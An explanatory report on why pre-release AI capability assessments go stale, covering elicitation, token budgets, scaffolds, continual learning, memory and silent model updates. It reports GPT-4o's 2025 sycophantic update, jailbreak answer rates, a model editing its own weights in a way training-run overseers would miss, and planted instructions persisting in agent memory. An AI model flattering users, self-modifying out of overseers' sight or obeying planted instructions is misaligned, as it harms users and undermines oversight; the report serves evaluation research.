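# Capability growth after release and how long pre-deployment AI assessments stay valid

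## What a capability assessment made before release covers

A pre-deployment assessment, completed before an AI model's release, consists of tests and a written judgement of what the model can do and what risks follow. Developers run most of these assessments themselves. Outside bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research non-profit METR, run further tests or review the developers' reports. The assessments focus on severe dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or sharply speed up AI research. The judgement helps developers decide whether to release the model and with which protections. How long it stays true depends on what the testers tested and what they concluded.

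### The parts of a released system

A commercial coding assistant, for example, is built on a language model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. A first, very large training run teaches the model to predict text. Post-training then uses worked examples (fine-tuning) and rewards for good results (reinforcement learning) to teach it to follow instructions and write code that runs.

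The weights by themselves only produce text. To fix a bug, the assistant also needs a scaffold, or harness, which is software that passes the programmer's request to the model, runs the commands the model returns, feeds the output back in and repeats the loop. The scaffold also gives the model access to tools, such as a command line, a file editor or web search, and may keep a memory, meaning notes from one session that the model receives in the next. Inference compute is the computation that all this uses, and testers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The assistant might get one try at the bug with a hundred thousand tokens, while ten million would let it run the code, read the error and start again many times. Along with all these components, the released system includes safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests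 and using separate classifiers to block them.

A model's capability depends on how it is run, such as the token budget it is given, as well as on its weights. When AISI tested models on two simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no technical skill to use the extra tokens.

Testers therefore try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to split a task into steps, giving it access to tools, picking the best of several answers, running it in an agent scaffold and having several copies of it criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The EU's Code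 of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation. But when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared eight developers' reports on their 2025 models with that requirement, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described any methods.

### From threat to release decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the common procedure. Testers identify a way the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for that harm, try to get the model to do them, and hold back or restrict the model if it succeeds.

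For the coding assistant, the threat might be that an unskilled person uses it to break into a company's network. Testers cannot try this on a real company, so they use proxies. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable computer. In a cyber range, it must work through many steps to compromise a simulated network. The testers give the model a scaffold, tools and a token budget, then count its successes. They compare the result with a threshold, a level of capability that the developer decided in advance would be too dangerous to release without extra safeguards.

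If the model fails the proxy, testers infer that it would fail at the real attack. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this inference holds only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real attack, so an unforeseen attack route breaks it. The testers must also have thought of the relevant threats, and their elicitation must have been good enough. Barnett and Thiergart consider many of these assumptions impossible to justify well at present, above all for AI systems that act on their own.

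The depth of testing also varies. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a relative assessment, which compares the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe enough. This takes days. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether the model can supply the skill that experts think most attackers lack, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, people carry out a stand-in for much of the attack, some with the model and some without. This is too expensive for many releases. After release, users have months to look for a better prompt or scaffold.

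One threshold in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, is whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable, and 0.58 on a virology test with images, where the expert average was 0.221. On a DNA design test, however, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, which is short of even the "low concern" level, though Anthropic doubts that this test tracks biological reality.

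Anthropic used judgement rather than a formula to interpret these numbers. It concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold and treated it as having done so. It judged that the model fell short of a higher threshold, the ability to replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic then released the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests, and let vetted organisations apply for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards. The case for release therefore depended on the safeguards as well as on the model's limitations.

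### Measurement, upper bound and forecast

A report on the coding assistant might make three kinds of claims that look alike. "It solved 40% of the exercises in this setup" is a measurement. "Nobody could get it to take over the simulated network" is usually treated as an upper bound on what it can do. "It will remain unable to do so for six months" is a forecast.

A capability assessment made before release records how a model performed on a particular test. If the test was sound, nothing that happens later can make that record false. Some tests are faulty, however. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists a scoring bug that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict marking on another benchmark that led to a 17% underestimate. Even an accurate record covers very little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot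 Prove*, notes that the result depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so the result can change while the model stays the same. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim reported without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with the same scaffold and a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary once the running text passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it was told after each one whether the answer was right. Partly because of these choices, McFadyen and colleagues warn against comparing most of their scores directly with published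 ones.

An upper bound is a much stronger claim, and a single reproducible success refutes it. Suppose that three months after release, an outsider writes a scaffold that splits the attack among five copies of the model and keeps a shared list of the machines already searched, and this system takes over the network. The 40% figure is still true because it describes the old setup. If the upper bound covered the weights under any scaffold, it is false and was already false on release day. If it covered only the tested scaffold, it still holds but no longer describes what users can do.

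How much evidence do failed attempts provide? Kaur works this out for a simple case. Suppose the model produces harmful output either at a worrying rate *p* or at half that rate, and *n* independent test prompts produce none. The clean result is then less probable under the worrying hypothesis than under the other by the factor

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set, reduces the odds of the worrying hypothesis to about 7% of their earlier value if the worrying rate is 1%, but only to about 77% if the rate is 0.1%. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur finds that a clean result on any number of prompts is almost no evidence about whether the model could produce the output under some form of elicitation.

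Improving elicitation helps more than adding prompts. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails once, the failure is as strong evidence of safety as a clean run of about 4,400 benchmark prompts at the 0.1% rate. If a campaign succeeds equally often against dangerous and safe models, its failure provides no evidence of safety.

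*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a provider's evaluation is a lower bound on capability and that providers should publish it as one, together with the elicitation conditions. This is right as a default, though an upper bound can be reasonable for a particular kind of attacker. Barnett and Thiergart allow that testers may be able to justify an upper bound for misuse if they can fine-tune the model and work without its safety training, while attackers have only monitored access. Testers lose this advantage when the developer publishes the weights.

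A forecast adds assumptions about what other people will build, and how fast. Anthropic made one about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected that this answer fits any probability from zero to a half, and doubted that staff could judge the upper limit of a model they had barely used. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied on its own test results and on evidence that arrived only after release, which was months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

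Forecasts also fail when progress outruns the assumed pace. AISI tracks the time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These figures compare successive models rather than one model over time, but a developer who used the eight-month figure to estimate how soon rival tools would make its own assessment obsolete would have expected the assessment to stay valid for too long.

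### The tested object and the served one

Developers train a model, freeze a snapshot (a fixed version of the weights), evaluate it and deploy it. This sequence makes sense only if users get the model that was tested, or one similar enough for the results to still apply. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to assess a model that is the same as, or very similar to, the one they deploy. It adds that methods for checking whether a later snapshot stays within acceptable bounds are not yet reliable.

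Even on launch day, the system assessed may not exactly match the one released. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's human testers generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous capability, but customers never receive that version. Developers also carry results over from one system to another. Anthropic measured the level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Claude Fable 5, because the two are the same underlying model. Anthropic continued to sell one model as two systems in November 2026, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

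Safeguards make the released system less useful to an attacker than the tested one, but a customer's scaffold may be better than anything the testers built. The gap between the two systems can widen after launch. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists changes that may call for new tests, including web search, longer context windows, fine-tuning for a particular field and new third-party agent frameworks. AISI regarded an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system and considered the science of evaluation too new to certify systems as safe.

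### Wrong on the day, or overtaken later

When a released system is more capable than its assessment implied, the testers may have missed a capability it already had. One well-documented cause is too small a token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million, with no change to the weights. AISI also found that tasks that take a skilled person longer need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its cyber ranges would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so an unchanged cap leads testers to miss more capability with each generation. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving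 within its usual budget.

A sound assessment can also become outdated when the system changes. If a coding assistant is assessed in January and gains web search and memory in March, the report may have been correct about the January version but doesn't cover the new features. New weights have the same effect. Anthropic gave AISI two successive checkpoints of a model called Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to solve both of AISI's cyber ranges. An assessment based on the older checkpoint would have been out of date even if the testers had made no mistakes.

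The outsider's scaffold falls between these cases. The weights had the potential from the start, but the technique for using it did not exist when testers assessed the model. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden capabilities out of models long after release, and the Frontier Model Forum expects that a model may fail a test with current tools but pass it with later ones. A workable dividing line is whether competent testers could have found the capability with the methods and budget available at the time. If so, the remedy is better elicitation before release. Otherwise, the developer needs a safety margin, which the Forum calls "buffer room", or an expiry date on the result. A provider that has kept the original snapshot can often tell which failure occurred by rerunning it, first with the old scaffold and a larger budget, then with the new scaffold.

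## Ways a released system can become more capable

How long an assessment stays valid depends partly on when a model can still learn. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), divides a model's life into pre-training, post-training and inference time, when people use the model. Earlier research on continual learning, the study of how models can learn new material without losing the old, assumed that learning happens in a dedicated training stage before deployment and is stored in the weights. Hou and colleagues find both assumptions too narrow for current systems. A developer can resume pre-training on newer text, mixing in some of the original data to limit forgetting. It can also repeat post-training and release revised versions, though each round may erode what the model learned in earlier ones. At inference time, a system can store information from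 the inputs and feedback it receives.

Hou and colleagues count a change at inference time as learning only if it persists, in the weights or in a memory store, and affects later replies. Sampling fifty answers and picking the best may improve the reply to one question, but it doesn't change the system. A released system can also improve without learning, when someone gives it a better scaffold, another tool or more compute.

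### Routes that change the weights

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of its Composer model almost continuously from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and converts users' responses into reward signals. Cursor then uses these signals to adjust all the weights, runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can encounter several versions of Composer in one day. The tests check for regressions, not for the gains in harmful capabilities that a danger assessment would check for.

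*Interactive Training* (2025) describes a smaller case involving NeuralOS, a model that simulates a computer's screen. Over 14 days, its developers gathered 746 demonstrations from real users, fed them into an ongoing fine-tuning run, and kept uploading new checkpoints to the public site.

Offline retraining on usage data draws on the same kind of information but leaves the weights fixed between versions. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the developer deploys a model, collects records of its interactions, extracts lessons from them, trains the model on the developer's own servers and deploys it again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that an evaluation of such a model remains valid until the next discrete update. This is true of the weights, though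 the software around them may change sooner. Cursor's checkpoints are discrete versions too, but a developer on a five-hour cycle could not complete an assessment of each one, because even the quickest that the Frontier Model Forum describes takes days.

A developer can also retrain a model on material unrelated to its use, such as newer text or harder practice tasks. Usage records then don't show what the new version has learned. Cursor did this with *Composer 2.5*, training it on harder tasks in more complex simulated environments.

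Composer 2.5 is also an example of third-party fine-tuning. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. An assessment of Kimi K2.5 would not cover what Cursor added. Other third parties fine-tune through a provider's service, where the provider keeps the weights and can inspect the training data. Cost is seldom an obstacle. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts typical fine-tuning costs below 1% of the original training cost.

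Changing a model's weights may not require a training run. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to its weights and graded answers, and let it run itself. The model traced its errors to particular weights and edited those weights, which raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points. The method uses only the kind of computation that serves ordinary requests, so an overseer who watches for training runs would miss it.

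### Routes that leave the weights alone

An agent with a memory can behave differently tomorrow with the same weights. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula for this, which in simplified notation is

*y* ~ *f*_θ(*x* ⊕ ψ(*M*; *q*)).

A model *f* with weights θ produces the output *y* from the current request *x* joined to whatever a search ψ with the query *q* retrieves from the memory *M*. Only *M* changes between sessions. Hou and colleagues also distinguish skills, which are pieces of code or tools that the model can call, and protocols, such as system prompts and rule files. Coding agents already keep such files, named CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md, and *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* counts them as early forms of continual learning.

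A new scaffold can include techniques that testers use to elicit capabilities, such as picking the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues stress that a wide range of people can develop such improvements.

New tools and permissions change what the system can access or affect. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues call these affordances in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* and distinguish them from capabilities. A coding assistant that gains permission to publish code directly is no more skilled than before, but its mistakes now reach customers. A risk assessment has to cover both affordances and capabilities. Finally, more inference compute gives the same system more tokens or more attempts per task.

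| Route | What changes | Who can do it | Who can see it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous updates from live use | Weights, every few hours | Provider | Provider; users may notice different behaviour | Yes, by restoring a saved checkpoint |
| Offline retraining on usage data | Weights, in separate versions | Provider | Provider, and the public if it announces the version | Yes, if the provider kept the old version |
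| Retraining unrelated to usage | Weights, in separate versions | Provider | As above | As above |
| Fine-tuning by third parties | A copy of the weights, or a small add-on to them | Anyone with open weights; customers of a tuning service | Whoever does it, and the provider if it hosts the result | Yes if hosted; nobody can recall downloaded copies |
| Memory, notes and skill files | Stored text and code | The agent, its user or the provider | Anyone with access to the store | Yes, by deleting the right entries |
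| New scaffold | Software around the model | Provider, customers, hobbyists | Its author; the provider may see only the requests | In one product, yes; a published scaffold stays available |
| New tools or permissions | What the system can reach and act on | Provider or customer | Whoever configures the system | Yes, but not the actions already taken |
| More inference compute | Tokens or attempts per task | Provider, or a user who pays | Both, through usage records | Yes, by cutting the budget |

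Undoing a change is harder in practice than the table suggests. To delete the right entries from a memory, someone must know which ones changed the agent's behaviour, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that keeping records for rolling back a deployed agent is not yet routine. People can at least read the entries. Hou and colleagues observe that storing information outside the weights takes fewer resources and makes it easier to inspect, but that the system recalls it less reliably.

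### Narrow and broad definitions of learning

Under a narrow definition, a system learns only when its weights change, but a broader definition also includes storing experience anywhere if doing so improves the system's later performance.

The case for the narrow definition starts from what people expect of a colleague. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning a huge bottleneck for AI, although many products already let users save instructions. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, make the argument precise. They compare an agent's memory to a diary, which helps only when its owner consults it, whereas someone who has absorbed a lesson can apply it anywhere. Their test is to withhold the notes and see what the agent can still do. If its weights have not changed,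 it is exactly as competent as on its first day. They extend the definition slightly to cover any lasting change in a trained component, such as an add-on to the weights.

Xu and colleagues also prove that notes can be an inefficient way to learn. Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts and the agent must learn what follows from combining any two. There are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. The frozen model can look up the pairs in its notes, and it gets at most a share *a* of the others right by reasoning from retrieved examples. To reach an overall accuracy *t* above *a*, it must store at least

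*N* × (*t* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

pairs. With 100 concepts, 60% accuracy on unseen pairs and a target of 90%, that is 3,713 of the 4,950 pairs. With 200 concepts it is 14,925. A suitable learner that updates weights needs a number of examples that depends on how complex the underlying rule is, which may be far smaller. But if the frozen model can work out the rule from a few examples, *a* reaches the target and the gap disappears. The theorem therefore supports the narrow definition most strongly where the material is unlike anything in the training data, such as one company's legal conventions.

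The broad definition starts from the system that people use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, writes one step of learning as

(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*),

where an update rule *U* takes the weights θ, the stored state *s* and some experience *e*, and returns new values of θ and *s*. If the weights are frozen, θ′ equals θ and all the learning is in *s*′. Psychology offers support for this view. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, reviewed definitions from several disciplines and concluded that one tied to a particular structure, such as connection weights, is too narrow to serve them all. On their own definition, a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change in a way that alters what it could do and how it reacts to that information.

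Hou and colleagues take a middle position, accepting that learning can happen outside the weights, but only if the system's own experience drives it. They regard a rule file that an engineer keeps improving as a substitute for learning, because a person does the revising. Pacchiardi and colleagues also count storage outside the weights as learning, but they exclude new versions from the provider and fine-tuning that a user starts, because neither is continuous and autonomous.

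An assessor who adopts the narrow definition will treat a system as unchanged even when its behaviour shifts. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety can degrade while the model stays fixed and only the stored experience grows. Xu and colleagues favour the narrow definition but describe a related danger. If an agent automatically saves text from untrusted sources, a malicious instruction it encounters once can affect every later session.

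The broad definition of learning is the safer choice for judging whether an assessment still holds, provided that the assessor records where the experience is stored. The definition alone does not distinguish changes by location or reach. It covers both a note in one customer's project and a weight update that reaches every customer, yet deleting the note restores the assessed system for that customer, while the update requires a new assessment. It also covers trivial cases, such as an agent that has stored a customer's address. New scaffolds, added tools and larger budgets need a separate check because they can raise capability without learning in either sense.

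### Hard cases

An agent that writes itself a manual after each job learns under the broad definition but not the narrow one, because it loses its new competence if the manual is removed. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) shows how small the difference between the two kinds of learning can be. When the running text grows too long, the paper's agent condenses it into questions and answers. The software then trains a small set of extra weights on them and discards the text. In the comparison system, the agent writes a summary and carries it forward as text. Both agents condense their experience for later use, but only the one with the trained weights learns in the narrow sense.

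The case for counting a library of reusable programs as learning is stronger than it is for a set of notes, because the agent can run the programs. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, writes code for each task it masters and calls that code again in later tasks. Hou and colleagues count this as continual learning, but Xu and colleagues do not, because Voyager still relies on the frozen model to combine its programs in new ways. The broad definition fits better here, since such libraries behave in some ways like trained weights. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports gains from evolved skills similar to those from fine-tuning. An agent can also forget skills stored in a library. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent with limited storage moved from geometry to number theory, and its new skills gradually overwrote useful old ones. Assessors also have to check whether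 a skill saved from one task is unsafe when the agent reuses it on another, a problem that *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines.

Suppose a provider optimises its system prompt on user logs. If a program rewrites the prompt and keeps whichever version scores best, the system has learned in the broad sense. Hou and colleagues would say it has not learned if an engineer reads the same logs and writes the same prompt. The distinction matters for a theory of learning but hardly at all for an assessment, because every user receives the same new prompt at once in both cases.

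Adding a router that sends hard questions to a stronger model can immediately improve a product's performance without any part of the product learning. An assessment of the weaker model alone then no longer describes the product, although on any single question the product can do no better than the best model it can reach. Xu and colleagues treat a selection policy trained on experience as a learning channel of its own. By that definition, the product does learn if the provider trains the router on records of which answers satisfied users, even though both language models stay the same.

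Users can get more out of a released system by becoming better at prompting, which doesn't change the system itself. Lövdén and colleagues allow a system to consist of smaller systems, as a group consists of its members, so one could say that the user and the model have learned together. For an assessor, it is more useful to say that the user has learned and that elicitation has improved. The provider cannot undo this by restoring an old checkpoint, because the same prompts would work on it too.

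### New abilities and newly revealed ones

In these cases, both definitions of learning leave open whether the model could already do the task on release day. An ability is newly revealed if the release-day weights already supported it and only the right prompt, scaffold or budget was missing. It is new if it depends on knowledge or skill that those weights lacked and the system has since acquired.

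A change in a system's weights does not reliably show that it has gained a new ability, and unchanged weights do not rule one out. Xu and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning changed how a model accessed its knowledge but not the knowledge itself. Even with frozen weights, an agent can learn to write programs in a newly invented language by reading its manual.

Researchers disagree about whether examples in a prompt teach a model something new or draw out an ability it already has. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, modelled pre-training text as a mixture of many hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a model can pick up such a task efficiently from examples in its prompt, and concluded that it is mostly identifying the task rather than learning it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the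 examples as activating the right part of the knowledge in the weights. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), however, notes that models also seem capable of some real learning from a prompt, inferring a rule from a large space of possibilities instead of choosing among skills they already have. So some good prompts supply knowledge the model lacked, and in the extreme case a prompt contains the whole solution.

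A change in a benchmark score does not show whether a system's ability has changed, because the score combines two quantities. As a simple model, let *c* be the share of tasks that are within the system's ability, and let *r* be the share of those that it solves in the given setup. The score is *c* × *r*. A coding assistant with *c* = 60% and *r* = two thirds scores 40%. If its score later rises to 50%, it may have gained new ability, with *c* growing to 75% while *r* stayed the same, or a better setup may have raised *r* to five sixths while *c* stayed at 60%. Other combinations of *c* and *r* would also give 50%. A falling score is just as ambiguous. Hou and colleagues describe research in which part of the apparent forgetting after fine-tuning was recoverable, because the model had kept the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task. A system can also learn something without its score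 changing, if the test does not cover what it learned.

An assessor has to change one part of the system at a time to separate the two quantities. Withholding the notes shows how much of a gain depends on them. Rerunning the release-day snapshot with a new prompt, which can expose a faulty assessment, also helps separate the two, provided that the prompt does not contain the missing knowledge. A failure on the rerun is weaker evidence than a success, because the assessor may not yet have found the prompt that brings out the ability.

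## Model updates after launch under an unchanged name

An assessor can rerun the release-day snapshot only while it exists and they have access to it. Customers know a model by its name, but the provider can change what runs under that name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, within a year of launch. Each update involved new post-training, but the name stayed the same. A silent update is a change of this kind that the provider does not announce, or announces only afterwards. An assessor who hasn't heard of the change has no reason to check whether the old results still apply.

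### What a customer can hold fixed

Software developers use a commercial model through an API, a programming interface, and include a model name in every request. Some names refer to a single snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point at a different version. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, the alias "gpt-5.6" leads to the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and "chat-latest" leads to a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved "chat-latest" to a newer snapshot in June, August and October 2026. In June the alias meant the latest of ChatGPT's "Instant" models, but by August it meant the latest model available to subscribers on two paid plans. OpenAI recommends models other than "chat-latest" for finished products.

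A date in a model's name usually marks a fixed snapshot, but most current names have no date. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) lists the API names of the 16 models it tests, and 14 have no date. A customer cannot tell from an undated name whether the provider may switch it to a different version of the model.

Snapshots also expire. When OpenAI announced a list of shutdowns in 2026, a developer replying to the *Deprecation notice* on its forum pointed out that the list included the alias "gpt-4-turbo" but not the dated snapshot behind it, so it was unclear whether the snapshot would be shut down too.

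Even a snapshot fixes only the weights. How much of the remaining system a customer controls depends on the kind of access:

| What the provider can change | User of a chat app | API customer | Someone running downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the name | Cannot fix them | Can, with a snapshot, until the provider retires it | Can |
| System prompt | Cannot fix the provider's part | Can fix the developer's part | Can |
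| Routing between models | Can only partly, by choosing a model | Can, by naming a specific model | Can |
| Thinking time per answer | Can choose a level, but not what the level means | Same | Can |
| Compression and serving software | Cannot | Cannot | Can |
| Staged rollouts and trials on some users | Cannot avoid them | Can avoid new weights, with a snapshot | Not affected |

Compression here mostly means quantisation, which stores each weight with less numerical precision. This makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its outputs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe how ChatGPT switches to particular models when a conversation shows acute distress, and moves paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reach a usage limit. During a staged rollout, two people who ask the same question on the same day may get answers from different weights.

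OpenAI also adjusts thinking time, a form of inference compute, after release. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light thinking settings of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February, so for 25 days users who had chosen Extended got less computation than before. The release notes describe these changes in an entry dated 4 February.

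### The ChatGPT study of 2023

The best-known measurement of such changes is now more than three years old. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models then behind ChatGPT. They sent the same prompts to each snapshot on eight tasks, left the system prompt at its default and turned down the randomness of the answers. These are some of their results, in per cent:

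| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labels a number as prime or composite | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Correctly counts "happy" numbers, defined by a digit rule | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Code passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Code passes once extra text is removed | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |
| Directly answers sensitive questions | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
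| Directly answers them under a jailbreak prompt | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |

The prime-number prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 followed it in March, writing 638 characters on average, but in June it wrote about four, usually just "No". The instruction raised its accuracy by 24 points in March and by almost nothing in June. The June version called almost every number composite, and since half the numbers were prime, it got about half of them right.

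Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers took it to prove. They said that fine-tuning changes behaviour often and cheaply. The first version of the study counted code as a failure if any other text surrounded it. The June model wrapped its code in formatting marks, so correct programs were counted as failures. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, they found that GPT-4's code had improved.

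The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composites and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one "composite". They judged all four model snapshots equally bad at the task. Chen and colleagues then balanced their own test set and still found a large fall in accuracy. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which have a small factor. The March version could identify the easy ones, for instance by using the fact that 16,450 is even.

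The criticism therefore holds for the code result but only partly for the prime-number result. With the prompt Chen and colleagues used, the June GPT-4 no longer carried out a procedure that had worked in March. They did not establish whether another prompt would have restored the procedure.

A change in answer format can also make a model look as if it has improved. GPT-4's score on questions that require several Wikipedia lookups rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, but in at least one case the March version had already found the right answer, in a format the surrounding software could not read. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes a July 2023 OpenAI post acknowledging that, although most metrics had improved, performance on some tasks might get worse.

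### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chen and colleagues could only guess why the models had changed, but OpenAI itself explained what caused a change in GPT-4o two years later. It began rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt, which reduced the sycophancy within hours. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

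In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account three days later. OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so learning from use was stored in the model's weights. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

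The update had passed its pre-launch review. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

OpenAI tested the new version but missed the change because its tests did not measure it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In its account, OpenAI says it checks "potentially frontier models" for whether they can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but does not say whether the April update went through these checks.

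### GardenBench and the fall of July 2026

Two days of user complaints exposed the GPT-4o problem, but detecting smaller changes requires measurement. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues built GardenBench to run every day. It has about 100 questions in 11 groups, such as naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a cipher or listing the stops between two stations. The models get one attempt and no tools, and software marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the expected text. A full run costs about $50. A correct answer with an added explanation counts as wrong, a weakness that critics also found in the 2023 study. The researchers defend the strict marking as a test of following instructions.

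In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and scored slightly lower on 27 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced on X that it had changed the model after deployment. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that this change may have caused the lower score.

That link is a weak inference. The fall started from a peak, and an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing has changed. OpenAI described its changes as enhancements. GardenBench uses the API, and OpenAI's API changelog lists no change to the model's weights or behaviour between 26 and 29 July. The trial ended the day before the announcement, so scores from before and after the announcement can't be compared. In the second half of August the model averaged 73%, close to its July peak, and the researchers found no consistent trend in any model.

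Other recent evidence points to a larger change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to the paper, none of the drift studies it reviews, including this one, reports its measurement resolution, which is the smallest change it could have detected.

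### How many questions a comparison needs

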